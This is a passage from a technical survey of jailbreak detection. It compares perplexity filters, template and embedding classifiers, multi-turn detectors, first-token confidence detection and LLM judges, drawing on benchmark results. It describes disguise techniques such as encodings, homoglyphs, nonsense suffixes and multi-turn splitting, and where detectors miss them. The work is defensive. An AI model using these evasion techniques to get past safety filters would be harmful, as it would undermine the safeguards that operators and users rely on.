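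When false alarms cluster like this, they affect fewer prompts. A 0.1% rate over 40 segments gives an average of 0.04 false alarms per prompt, however they are distributed. If no two fell in the same prompt, the detector would flag 4% of prompts. If they came in groups of ten, it would flag 0.4%, and if every segment of a flagged prompt set off an alarm, only 0.1%. The 3.9% figure is therefore close to the worst case, provided that the 0.1% rate holds for segments cut from long documents. It may not hold if the operator measured it on short, complete prompts. Clustering also means that the detector may flag the same people repeatedly, such as the person who wrote the security manual.

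An operator could reduce false alarms by requiring two flagged segments instead of one. With 40 independent segments, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, this would lower the share of harmless prompts flagged from 3.9% to about 0.08%. The improvement would be smaller if false alarms cluster in the same prompts. Many-shot prompts should usually still trigger an alarm because almost every segment contains harmful text, but a jailbreak confined to a single segment would get through.

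Prompt Guard 2 flags explicit attempts to override a model's instructions, whether or not the text is harmful. A many-shot prompt may contain no such attempt, so a guard trained to recognise harmful content is probably better for scanning the segments.

### Detecting jailbreaks across a conversation

Splitting text into segments hides any pattern that extends beyond one segment. This matters most when an attacker spreads a harmful request over many messages that each look innocent. In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) describe a detector they built for such cases at the security company Zscaler.

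Their detector first uses a small language model to process each turn (one message from the user or the assistant) separately, producing a summary of the turn and a representation of each token. A second network then compares the summaries to find patterns across turns, such as a return to a subject the assistant had refused to discuss. It can also use the token representations when the wording matters. The detector outputs a single probability that the conversation is a jailbreak.

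Processing turns separately saves much computation because language models use attention, which compares every token with every other. Joining 24 turns of 256 tokens would give 6,144 tokens and about 37.7 million comparisons in each layer. Processing the turns one at a time takes about 1.6 million, and the second stage adds relatively few.

Hu and colleagues trained the detector on 98,626 conversations and tested it on another 14,038, of which 5,856 were jailbreaks:

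| Detector | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Same first stage, with turn summaries averaged | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four turns only | 36.2% | 3.4% |

The second row shows how much the comparison between turns contributes. Averaging the summaries gives every turn equal weight, so one harmful message among many innocent ones has little effect on the result.

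The lead over the Claude models is harder to interpret. Most of the harmless test conversations came from the same four public collections as the training data, and the training and test data covered many of the same attack strategies. Hu and colleagues removed matching conversations, but their detector, unlike the general-purpose models, had still trained on similar material. Language models or scripts generated 3,211 of the 5,856 test jailbreaks. Jailbreaks made up 42% of the test set. If they made up one conversation in a thousand, only about 3% of the detector's alarms would be correct.

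The results also don't show how well the detector would handle many-shot jailbreaks, because none of the test set's listed sources supplies them. The detector cuts each turn to 256 tokens, so it would discard nearly all of a many-shot prompt sent as one message. If the operator first split the invented dialogue into turns, the detector would keep only the last 24 turns, or about 12 examples. A dozen openly harmful examples might be enough for the detector to flag the prompt, but Hu and colleagues did not test this.

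## Short prompts that disguise their wording

A short disguised prompt may contain only a dozen words, and the disguise hides the few that a filter would have flagged. A many-shot prompt, by contrast, contains hundreds of harmful examples for a filter to detect.

Published disguises fall into four broad classes. Encodings replace ordinary writing with another notation, which looks like random letters, digits or symbols. Altered characters give words odd spellings, spacing or letters but leave them roughly legible. Prompts in less common languages look like normal sentences to people who speak them. Machine-generated suffixes are strings of nonsense added after a readable request.

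### Little text, but an odd appearance

A disguise changes the tokens that a guard has learned to associate with harm. *Homoglyphs* are an extreme case. *Data interference* (2025) defines them as characters that look identical or nearly identical but have different codes in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. If a prompt replaces the Latin "a" with the Cyrillic "а", a reader notices nothing, but the guard receives tokens it has rarely processed.

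The model behind a guard is often larger than the guard and may still recover the meaning of a prompt that the guard cannot read. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) describes this mismatch for encoded prompts and proposes a filter that ignores meaning. The software that splits text into tokens usually gives a common word a single token but breaks unfamiliar strings into many short pieces. The filter divides the number of characters in a prompt by the number of tokens and flags prompts with a low ratio. On more than 100,000 prompts, this separated encoded text from ordinary text almost perfectly, even when the prompts were very short. The filter needs very little compute because no language model has to run.

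A disguise is strong evidence of a jailbreak if harmless users rarely produce anything like it. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is a jailbreak, and 20% of jailbreaks are encoded but only 0.1% of harmless prompts are. A million prompts would then include 200 encoded jailbreaks and 999 encoded harmless prompts. Finding that a prompt is encoded would raise the chance that it is a jailbreak from 0.1% to about 17%. That is a good reason to check the prompt more carefully but a poor reason to block it, since about five out of six encoded prompts would still be harmless and might come from programmers, puzzle fans or students learning about ciphers.

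Most people who write in less common languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic are not disguising anything, so a filter that treated the language itself as suspicious would mainly flag ordinary speakers.

### Perplexity filters

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of *N* tokens it is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(token | earlier tokens)),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave each token after processing the ones before it. This equals one divided by the average token probability, if the average is a geometric mean. When the average probability is 0.1, the perplexity is 10. When it is 0.001, the perplexity is 1,000. A perplexity filter flags any prompt that scores above a threshold, whatever the prompt asks for.

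Two papers from 2023 tested such filters on jailbreaks, soon after other researchers published a program that searches for suffixes automatically. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) generated 1,407 prompts with that program and scored them using GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. But some of the about 175,000 harmless prompts they scored had a perplexity ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these were single words or short phrases, often with code, mathematics, misspellings, unusual symbols or words from other languages.

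Short texts produce noisy scores because one surprising token has a large effect on the average. Suppose that every token in a prompt has a probability of 0.1, except for one with a probability of one in a million. In a five-token prompt, the unlikely token raises the perplexity from 10 to 100. In a 50-token prompt, the perplexity rises only to about 12.6.

A typing error can be enough to push a short, harmless sentence over a perplexity filter's threshold. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2 gives "This film is good" a perplexity of about 137. Doubling the final "d" raises it to about 1,045, which is above the threshold of 1,000 that worked best for Alon and Kamfonas.

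Code and web addresses score highly because they contain names and symbols that are hard for a model to predict. For less common languages, the problem is the scoring model. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), which uses perplexity to identify machine-written text, attributes GPT-2's weaker and less stable estimates for languages other than English to the model's mostly English training data.

Alon and Kamfonas reduced false alarms by training a classifier on both perplexity and length. Harmless prompts with extreme perplexity were often very short, whereas suffix attacks were longer because they added text to a full request. The classifier caught 355 of 359 suffix attacks in the test data. The overall scores imply at most a few false alarms among roughly 26,000 harmless prompts, though those prompts came from the same collections as the training data. The classifier caught none of the 23 jailbreaks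 written by people, because their wording was as predictable as ordinary prose.

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tried a second version that scores a prompt in runs of ten tokens and uses the highest score. This stops readable text from diluting the score of a short string of nonsense, but a run of ten tokens is itself a short text, so its score is just as noisy. They set each threshold just high enough that no plainly worded harmful request in their test set would trigger it.

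Both versions caught at least 99% of the suffix attacks. Averaged over five scoring models, the whole-prompt filter also flagged about 6% of harmless instructions, and the ten-token version about 9%. The rate ranged from 2% to 16% depending on the model and version. Jain and colleagues considered these rates far too high for blocking prompts, but thought the filter could help choose which prompts to examine further. They also found that the search programs of the time could not easily produce suffixes that were both fluent and effective, and warned that this might change.

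Google DeepMind obtained much lower false-positive rates with a filter for instructions that an attacker had planted in emails (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*). The filter caught 75% of machine-generated strings aimed at Gemini 1.5 Flash with no false alarms, and 68% of those aimed at Gemini 1.5 Pro at a 1% false-positive rate. It performed poorly on attacks in readable language. Emails are probably more uniform than the prompts people send to a chatbot, and Shi and colleagues caution that one threshold may not suit text containing code, web addresses or mathematics.

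*Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* describes a later method that works on individual tokens, so it can indicate which part of a prompt is suspicious.

### Cleaning and decoding the text

Another approach is to undo the disguise and pass the result to an ordinary guard. When the disguise consists of altered characters, undoing it is called normalising. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a detector of AI-written text, first replaces look-alike letters with the ones they imitate, then standardises quotation marks and dashes, strips accents, and removes invisible formatting characters and surplus spaces. Replacing look-alikes requires a purpose-made table, because Unicode's normalisation rules treat look-alikes from different alphabets as different letters.

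A shorter table can work better than a longer one. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), also about detecting AI-written text, compares a table of 47 pairs with Unicode's full list of confusable characters. The full list removed 98% of the substituted characters and the short table only 62%, yet detection recovered only with the short table. With the full list, four of nine detectors also wrongly flagged more human writing as AI-written, while the short table caused no increase. Presumably the full list also changes characters that people use for ordinary reasons. Stripping accents carries a similar risk, since in Polish it turns *sąd* (court) into *sad* (orchard).

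The closest evidence on moderation comes from *Baszta* (2026), a Polish safety classifier that assigns prompts to categories of harm. In a test on 520 prompts, extra spaces between letters changed 10% of its decisions without a cleaning step and 2.4% with one. Look-alike letters changed 5.5% without cleaning and none with it. The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, was 0.496 on undisguised prompts. Extra spaces lowered it to 0.409, and cleaning brought it back to 0.485. Cleaning can at best restore a classifier's performance on plain text, which was modest here.

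Cleaning also removes the evidence that someone altered the text. *DeBERTa-ConPara* performed better when its developers trained it on raw text and normalised only the text it had to classify, because cleaning the training data deleted the examples of tampering. An operator could keep the raw and cleaned versions of a prompt and count the differences, since a substitution in every third word is probably deliberate, while one odd character may be an accident.

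Encoded text needs decoding before a guard can classify it. The input scanner in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) could handle look-alike letters directly but needed to decode some encoded instructions first. If the operator does not know which encoding a prompt uses, the software has to try several and classify each readable result. Each extra version it classifies makes a false alarm more likely, as with the segments of a long prompt.

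An operator can have a language model rewrite the whole prompt instead of reversing a particular disguise. When Jain and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5-Turbo, the success rate of suffix attacks on the open model Vicuna fell from 79% to 5%, which was also the rate for harmful requests with no suffix. The rewriting model sometimes refused to rewrite a harmful request, which acted as an unintended extra filter. But rewriting harmless instructions made the answers about 10% worse on a standard quality test. Rewriting also adds a delay, because the main model cannot start until the rewritten prompt is ready. Shi and colleagues note that a classifier, by contrast, can run at the same time as the main model.

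### Judges that can process the disguise

A general-purpose judge may be able to work out a disguised request without a separate decoding step. It could then classify the underlying request, and would not have to flag a harmless question just because its format is odd.

*SinoGlyphBench* (2026) tests this on Chinese text with altered characters. In one version of its instructions, the judge must copy out the visible text, recover the intended message only where the text supports it, and then judge the meaning. That version also includes the line "Obfuscation itself is not a violation." A characters-per-token filter does the opposite and flags prompts by their disguise alone, though it could be used to select prompts for the judge.

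The judge has to be capable enough to decipher the prompt. Otherwise it may label the prompt harmless, even if the model it protects can understand it. This could happen if the operator uses a smaller model as the judge, or turns off the judge's reasoning to save time while the main model reasons at length.

### Detection rates by technique in BELLS-O

Waibl and colleagues ran 14 judges and the five jailbreak and prompt-injection guards on the same requests in different wrappers. The judges received no hint that a prompt might be disguised. The table gives the median rates for each technique, in BELLS-O's order and groups.

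| Group | Technique | Detection: guards | Detection: judges | False positives: guards | False positives: judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language and symbols | Encoding | 54.7% | 91.4% | 43.0% | 2.1% |
| Language and symbols | Less common language | 16.6% | 80.2% | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| Language and symbols | Data-format wrapper | 89.4% | 96.2% | 82.0% | 43.5% |
| Language and symbols | ASCII art | 43.1% | 10.1% | 44.0% | 0.5% |
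| Language and symbols | Altered words | 38.4% | 91.0% | 51.0% | 0.5% |
| Language and symbols | Nonsense suffix | 10.3% | 90.8% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Psychological | Five kinds of scenario, pooled | 70.5% | 85.9% | 70.0% | 16.8% |
| Prompt structure | Harmless examples first | 5.6% | 91.7% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Prompt structure | Request among harmless ones | 6.5% | 89.4% | 5.0% | 1.0% |

Each detection rate for a single system is uncertain by up to about 4 percentage points. Each false-positive rate is uncertain by up to about 10, because there were only 100 harmless prompts per technique. A cautious test is whether the gap between two rates exceeds the sum of their margins, which is 8 points for detection and 20 for false positives. Every detection gap between guards and judges passes this test except the one for data-format wrappers, which is 6.8 points. The false-positive gaps for encoding,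 data-format wrappers, ASCII art, altered words and psychological scenarios also pass, but the other four do not.

These margins account for chance in which prompts were chosen, but not in which products were. With only five guards, the median is one product's score. The median guard caught about 10% of the prompts with nonsense suffixes. Lakera Guard, however, caught 92% and flagged 8% of the harmless ones, a result within the margins of the median judge. The suffixes were also fixed imitations of the published kind.

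Some guards flagged harmful and harmless prompts at almost the same rate. PIGuard flagged 80% of harmful encoded prompts and 79% of harmless ones. It flagged every prompt in a data-format wrapper, whether harmful or harmless. When a request was placed among harmless ones, it flagged 6.5% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless requests. PIGuard was apparently detecting the wrapper. GPT-5.2, by contrast, flagged 94% of harmful encoded prompts and none of the harmless ones.

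The other judges detected between 29% and nearly 100% of harmful encoded prompts. Two Claude models had the highest detection rates but also very high false-positive rates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 98% of the harmful prompts but also flagged 81% of harmless encoded ones, probably because Anthropic's classifiers blocked many of them before the judge could reply.

ASCII art, which draws letters as pictures made of keyboard characters, is the only technique on which the median guard detected more than the median judge. This does not mean that guards were better at identifying harm, because the two that caught most of the harmful prompts, LLM Guard and PIGuard, also flagged 100% and 88% of the harmless ones. Most judges flagged few prompts of either kind, presumably because they could not make out the words. The detection rates do not measure how much harm the prompts would cause, because Waibl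 and colleagues did not test whether a model would answer them, and a model that cannot make out a request cannot answer it.

Judges also raised many false alarms on data-format wrappers. Some of these wrappers include instructions to ignore the model's safety training, and a judge may reasonably treat those as harmful whatever the request is.

The techniques in the last three rows of the table don't disguise their wording. The two prompt-structure techniques surround a request with ordinary questions and answers, so a guard trained on what attacks look like has very little to detect. The psychological scenarios, such as role-play and appeals to authority, are much easier to recognise. The median guard caught 70.5% of the harmful requests in these kinds of scenario, but it also flagged 70% of the harmless ones.

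## Templates that detectors recognise

A shared template is easier to recognise than most jailbreaks because its wording barely changes between users. An operator can search for exact copies, look for characteristic phrases, measure similarity to stored examples or train a classifier. The later methods tolerate more rewording but usually flag more harmless text.

### From exact copies to learned patterns

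To find exact copies, the operator stores the fixed part of each known template, and the filter checks whether a prompt contains it. In the imitation template about the old baker, the fixed part is the description of the bakery, not the question at the end. The filter can standardise spacing, capitals and look-alike letters first, but a single changed word still prevents a match. False alarms are rare because nobody writes the same several hundred words by coincidence. Most come from people quoting a template, such as a teacher who pastes one in and asks the model to explain it.

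Characteristic phrases survive more editing. A regular expression, which is a search pattern that can contain gaps and alternatives, might look for "old baker" followed within 30 words by "every question". It would match any version that kept those words, along with a few harmless stories about bakers. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Claude receives a known jailbreak and proposes a regular expression to match it. A program then tests the pattern. If the pattern misses the jailbreak, matches a prompt from a harmless set or takes too long to check, Claude gets that feedback and tries again, up to five times. This removes patterns that are plainly too broad, but a pattern that passes can still match harmless prompts outside the test set.

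Comparing a prompt with stored examples gives a graded score. One simple measure is the share of a template's five-word sequences that also occur in the prompt. If someone replaces a random share *q* of the words, the expected share of sequences left intact is

(1 − *q*)⁵.

Replacing 2% of a template's words leaves about 90% of its word sequences intact, replacing 10% leaves 59%, and replacing 30% leaves 17%. Accidental matches are uncommon, but a harmless prompt may score highly if it and the jailbreak both borrow from the same popular text.

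A sentence encoder can match a template despite much heavier rewording. It turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, describe a guard called Semantic Codebooks that compares prompts in several languages with a fixed collection of jailbreaks and needs no training. But embeddings also capture subject matter, so a sincere short story about a baker and an apprentice could score close to the bakery template. A long template also outweighs a short payload, so replacing a harmful question with one about lemon cake may hardly change the embedding or the score.

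A trained classifier can combine many weak signals that no one has written down as rules. In *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, Galinkin and Sablotny (2024) fed prompt embeddings into a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote. The classifier did better than most public detectors and worked to some extent on unseen prompts. Retraining it takes little compute because the encoder stays the same. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak filters, concludes that trained classifiers generalise better to new jailbreaks than fixed rules do.

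*AttentionDefense* (2025) compares classifiers trained on embeddings with classifiers trained on a small model's attention to its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). The attention-based classifiers detected both known and new jailbreaks better, although embeddings were still useful for identifying known attacks.

False alarms from a trained classifier are harder to predict than those from a rule, because the operator cannot look up which words caused them. The classifier may wrongly flag game scripts, fictional characters and long lists of instructions if the jailbreaks in its training data contained similar text.

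### What a trained detector has learned

If every jailbreak in the training data uses a template and no harmless example does, a classifier can separate the two groups perfectly without learning anything about harm. A high detection rate on templated attacks would not reveal this, because a classifier that detects templates and one that detects harm would both flag them.

A fair test of a detector needs harmful and harmless requests, each with and without a template. A detector that responds to harm should flag the harmful requests in either form. One that responds to templates should flag everything inside a template, including a harmless question about lemon cake, and miss harmful requests made without one.

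Some developers detect the template itself. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) describes FrameShield, a detector that uses a model's internal representation of a request's framing but not of its goal. Its performance usually changed little on prompts with harmful goals absent from its calibration data. This is useful against a template that accepts any payload, but a detector that ignores the goal cannot distinguish a harmful payload from a harmless one.

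### The BELLS study

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) tested five specialised guards and six general-purpose judges on a benchmark called BELLS. The benchmark started with 990 plain prompts, divided equally into harmless, borderline and harmful. The harmful third contained 30 prompts in each of 11 categories, from harassment to chemical and nuclear weapons. GPT-4 assigned the first labels, and two safety experts had to agree on every borderline or harmful label.

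The researchers then turned the plain prompts into more than 5,000 jailbreaks of three types. Narrative jailbreaks insert a request into a template, often one from a public collection. Syntactic ones alter or encode the text. Generative ones come from a program in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a request. Of the 4,165 jailbreaks with a harmful request, 3,557 were narrative, 548 syntactic and 60 generative. The overall detection rate is weighted slightly more evenly, but narrative jailbreaks still carry 70% of the weight.

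Each judge received a short instruction to answer 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. The tests took place in January and February 2025.

| System | Kind | Jailbreaks detected | Plain harmful requests detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Judge | 86.8% | 86.6% | 1.5% |
| Grok 2 | Judge | 89.0% | 84.0% | 7.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Judge | 89.6% | 78.6% | 6.2% |
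| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Judge | 82.7% | 80.7% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Judge | 60.5% | 76.4% | 0.7% |
| Mistral Large | Judge | 64.4% | 87.0% | 10.6% |
| NeMo | Guard | 79.5% | 86.2% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | Guard | 77.8% | 66.5% | 10.1% |
| LLM Guard | Guard | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| LangKit | Guard | 54.9% | 23.6% | 6.3% |
| Prompt Guard | Guard | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% |

The paper appears to have swapped the headings of the two detection columns in its main results. The figures under the jailbreak heading match the averages of its separate results for plain requests, so the table above reverses the headings.

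LLM Guard caught about 80% of jailbreaks and almost none of the plain harmful requests, so it can't have been responding mainly to harm. Prompt Guard showed the same pattern at lower rates. Neither flagged any of the 30 plain requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while GPT-4 flagged all of them. The two guards also failed on simple encodings, as one would expect if they had learned what particular attacks look like.

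LLM Guard did, however, detect known templates well. It caught more jailbreaks than DeepSeek V3 or Mistral Large and flagged none of the 330 plain harmless prompts. But both LLM Guard and Prompt Guard raised many false alarms on harmless requests inside jailbreaks.

Mariaccia and colleagues ranked the systems by a single score,

¼ × jailbreak detection + ¼ × plain detection + ½ × (1 − false-positive rate).

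GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.926, and all six judges ranked above all five guards. The differences are smaller than they look, because a detector that flagged nothing or everything would score 0.5. The best guard, NeMo, scored 0.820 and the lowest-ranked judge scored 0.825, a difference well within the margins of error. The distinction between judges and guards is also less clear for NeMo, because the version tested was GPT-3.5 with an elaborate set of instructions.

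The "bitter lesson" in the paper's title is AI researchers' term for the tendency of general methods with more computing power to beat specialised ones. Five guards are a small sample to base such a lesson on. Mariaccia and colleagues say that their results may not apply to other products, and they could not test the private filters of the large AI companies. GPT-4 may also have had a small advantage because it supplied the first labels.

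A stronger objection is that LLM Guard and Prompt Guard are designed to spot jailbreaks, so missing a plain harmful question is not a failure at their own task. Mariaccia and colleagues reply that a real filter must deal with both kinds of prompt. That is a good argument against using either guard alone, but it has little bearing on a service that runs one of them beside a content guard.

Content guards sometimes did better than judges. Mariaccia and colleagues tested Llama Guard 4 only on plain requests, and it caught about 63% of them on average, fewer than any judge. But in the expert advice category it caught 47%, while GPT-4 caught 30% and DeepSeek V3 caught 3%. The judges received no policy on what counted as harmful, which probably matters more for requests for advice than for requests about bombs.

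The results also date from early 2025. Mariaccia and colleagues warned that newer versions of the guards could perform differently, though they expected newer general-purpose models to strengthen the trend. Waibl and colleagues later compared a wider range of guards and judges in BELLS-O, the successor to this benchmark.

### A known template around a harmless request

Suppose someone puts a harmless question about lemon cake into a template that thousands of people have used to get harmful answers. Flagging the prompt is an error if the operator's rule forbids only harmful requests, but correct if the rule forbids attempts to override the model's safeguards, because the template is such an attempt whatever question it contains.

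There are good reasons for the second rule. Few people need a jailbreak to ask a harmless question, such as one about cake, so blocking these prompts does little harm. Some users may be checking that a template still works before they insert a harmful request, and flagging the test gives the operator an early warning. On this view, the false-positive rate should be measured on real traffic, where such prompts are rare.

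A detector that only recognises templates leaves plain harmful requests to the model's own refusals, which are not always reliable. Mariaccia and colleagues found that models often answered requests they had separately classified as harmful, at rates of up to 30% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than 50% for Mistral Large. Later models may do better, but an operator should measure their refusals before relying on them.

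Even under a rule against jailbreaks, a trained detector can raise false alarms. Someone who pastes in a known template has probably tried to bypass the safeguards, but someone who asks the model to play a strict job interviewer has not, even if the prompt resembles a jailbreak. An operator can therefore defend blocking close copies of known templates more easily than blocking everything that a classifier flags as similar.

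Benchmarks also have to decide how to score harmless requests inside jailbreak templates. BELLS excludes them on the grounds that the template makes them ambiguous, while BELLS-O counts flags on them as false positives. A guard that flags many of these requests could therefore have a much higher false positive rate on BELLS-O than on BELLS.

### Detecting a template from the model's first word

A detector can measure how the protected model responds to a prompt instead of comparing the prompt with earlier jailbreaks. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector called Free Jailbreak Detection (FJD) that uses only the first token of the reply.

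The model's confidence is the highest probability it gives to any candidate for that token. In many of the tests, confidence was lower for jailbreaks than for harmless prompts. One possible reason is that a jailbreak splits the probability between complying and refusing. Another is that jailbreaks are unlike most of the model's training data.

FJD increases the difference in two ways. It adds a sentence such as "You are a good Assistant." before the prompt, which raises confidence more for harmless prompts than for jailbreaks. It also divides the model's raw scores for the candidate tokens by a number τ, called the temperature, before converting them to probabilities:

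*P* = max softmax(*f*(*a* ∥ *x*)/τ).

Here *x* is the prompt, *a* is the added sentence, *f* gives the raw scores, and softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. The detector flags the prompt if *P* falls below a threshold.

Temperature can change which of two prompts gets the higher confidence. Suppose the raw scores for three candidate tokens are 10, 9 and 1 after one prompt, and 10, 8 and 8 after another. At a temperature of 1, the top candidate has a probability of 73% after the first prompt and 79% after the second. At a temperature of 2, the figures are 62% and 58%. The second falls further because that prompt has two fairly strong alternatives, which both gain probability as the temperature rises. Chen and colleagues used training data to choose the temperature for each model.

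The method adds little computing time because the model has to compute these probabilities anyway. Answering a set of harmless prompts took 394 seconds without a detector and 396 seconds with FJD. It took 405 seconds with GradSafe, which computes gradients, and 1,568 seconds with SmoothLLM, which has the model answer ten altered copies of each prompt and compares the answers. FJD also works with a closed model if the provider reveals token probabilities.

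Chen and colleagues mainly report the AUC, another name for the AUROC: the chance that a random jailbreak gets a more suspicious score than a random harmless prompt. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give about 0.5. These are some of the results on the open model Guanaco-13B:

| Template | Perplexity | GradSafe | FJD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play persona ("aim") | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
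| Imitation developer mode | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Refusal suppression | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Prefix injection, version 1 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Prefix injection, version 2 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Average of 13 templates | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

On the well-known "aim" template, perplexity did little better than chance, while FJD and GradSafe ranked most jailbreaks above harmless prompts. Perplexity had an AUC of 0.01 on refusal suppression, which discourages the phrases models use to decline. In about 99 of 100 random pairs of a jailbreak and a harmless prompt, a filter looking for high perplexity ranked the harmless prompt as more suspicious, because the jailbreak was more predictable text.

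This can happen because many handmade templates consist of long, fluent prose, whereas ordinary prompts are often short and contain names, code or typing errors. An AUC near zero is still informative, because flagging low perplexity instead would raise the score on refusal suppression to about 0.99. But that change would lower the score on the first version of prefix injection, which dictates how the reply should begin, from 0.96 to 0.04. It would also flag a lot of well-written harmless text. The average AUC of 0.49 does not show how widely the scores vary.

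FJD's results depend heavily on the model. Its AUC on the "aim" template was at least 0.90 on all six open models in the main tests, but on the developer-mode template it fell to 0.62 on Guanaco-7B. On Vicuna-13B, the AUC on "aim" was 0.22 without the added sentence, because that model was usually more confident when replying to the jailbreak than to a harmless prompt. Adding the sentence raised the AUC to 0.95.

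FJD's false-positive rates were high for a filter that blocks prompts. On Llama 2 7B, it had an AUC of 0.96 against AutoDAN, a program that generates readable jailbreaks. It caught 93% of those jailbreaks but flagged 13% of harmless prompts. On Vicuna-7B, it caught 68% of the jailbreaks and flagged 23% of harmless prompts. The harmless prompts came from ordinary conversations, reasoning problems and language tests, so these results do not show how often FJD would flag a harmless request inside a template.

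Chen and colleagues improved the detector by replacing the handwritten sentence with one learned from examples, a set of numbers that the model processes like words. On Vicuna-7B, this raised the AUC on AutoDAN from 0.80 to 0.997. On encoded prompts, which were absent from the training examples, the AUC rose from 0.86 to 0.93. The original version failed against an attack designed with full access to both the model and the detector, with an AUC of 0.48 on Vicuna-7B. Its AUC was about 0.9 when the attack had been designed on a different model.

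### Detectors on unfamiliar datasets

A detector can do well on new prompts from the dataset it was trained on and poorly on prompts from elsewhere. Qiu and Li tested this by training detectors on each of four datasets and running them without adjustment on the other three, giving 12 pairs of training and test datasets.

Their detector, JDPI, begins with a sentence encoder. Contrastive training adjusts the encoder so that two prompts with the same label get similar embeddings and two with different labels get dissimilar ones. JDPI then groups the harmful examples into clusters, does the same with the harmless ones, and stores the centre of each cluster as a prototype. For a new prompt, it measures the distance to the nearest harmful prototype, *d*ₕ, and to the nearest harmless one, *d*₀, and computes

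*p* = exp(−*d*ₕ/*T*) / (exp(−*d*ₕ/*T*) + exp(−*d*₀/*T*)),

where *T* controls how sharply the score changes with distance. A prompt much closer to a harmful prototype gets a high score. Because the prototypes may represent a subject, a style or a kind of attack, the method alone does not determine whether JDPI responds to harm or to templates.

The table gives JDPI's accuracy, which is the share of all items, harmful and harmless, that it classified correctly. The last row shows the accuracy of labelling every item harmful.

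| Trained on | WildGuardMix | WildJailbreak | BeaverTails | TomGibbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 94.1% | 92.0% | 68.5% | 77.5% |
| WildJailbreak | 90.9% | 95.2% | 61.1% | 74.0% |
| BeaverTails | 73.3% | 63.7% | 80.5% | 70.4% |
| TomGibbs | 66.9% | 61.3% | 63.5% | 89.7% |
| No detector, everything called harmful | 53.1% | 51.8% | 55.4% | 63.4% |

Only the two transfers between WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak kept accuracy above 90%. Qiu and Li found that some prompts appeared in both the development data of one collection and the test data of the other. They do not give the number of shared prompts, so the effect on accuracy is unclear. The two collections also contain similar kinds of synthetic jailbreaks, which would make transfer easier even without exact copies. Average accuracy was 71.9% over all 12 transfers and 68.0% without these two.

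The overlap matters for other research because the two datasets are convenient to use together. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes a guard called ARBITER, trained on WildGuardMix, and presents its results on WildJailbreak as an "out-of-domain evaluation". Qiu and Li drew and split their own samples, so the overlap may differ in the ARBITER test. Anyone using both datasets should remove shared prompts first.

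Qiu and Li also trained an ordinary classifier on the same embeddings. JDPI's average accuracy over the 12 transfers was 1.6 percentage points higher than the classifier's. JDPI missed more harmful items (26% against 17%) but flagged fewer harmless ones (33% against 47%). At those thresholds, neither would be usable on unfamiliar traffic.

The poor transfers also have causes other than unfamiliar templates. BeaverTails pairs each question with an answer and labels the pair, so the same question can be safe in one example and unsafe in another. TomGibbs contains coded requests, some of them spread over several messages, and supplied far fewer training examples than the other datasets.

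On TomGibbs, the classifier was 95% accurate on complete prompts. But when Qiu and Li fed it the same conversations turn by turn with the same threshold, it flagged every conversation at some point, harmful or not. JDPI flagged 22% of the harmless conversations when it could use the user's earlier messages. It flagged 45% of those that contained harmful words but had a harmless purpose, and none of the entirely harmless ones.

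## Checking the model's answer together with the prompt

Even a disguised prompt usually draws a reply in plain language, so an answer filter can catch requests that a prompt filter misses. But a filter that checks only the answer can misjudge it. It can miss a harmful answer, because "Yes, but double the second ingredient" might be advice about a cake or a poison. It can also flag a harmless one, such as a list of cleaning products that give off toxic gas when mixed, written for a parent who asked which bottles to store apart.

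Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a well-documented attempt to deal with this problem, began in 2025 as separate filters for prompts and answers. By 2026 they scored each answer together with its prompt.

### Plain-language rules and synthetic data

The classifiers are named after a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. In Anthropic's example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but block recipes for mustard gas. The permitted categories help limit false alarms, since a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry might flag chemistry homework.

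Sharma and colleagues turned the rules into training data using a language model that had not been trained to refuse. The model wrote prompts for each category, then harmful and harmless answers. They added translations, paraphrases and versions in the style of known jailbreaks, and had a model generate further attacks from descriptions of published techniques. They also included harmless prompts from contractors. To cover a new kind of harm, a developer can add a rule, generate examples and retrain, without first collecting real attacks.

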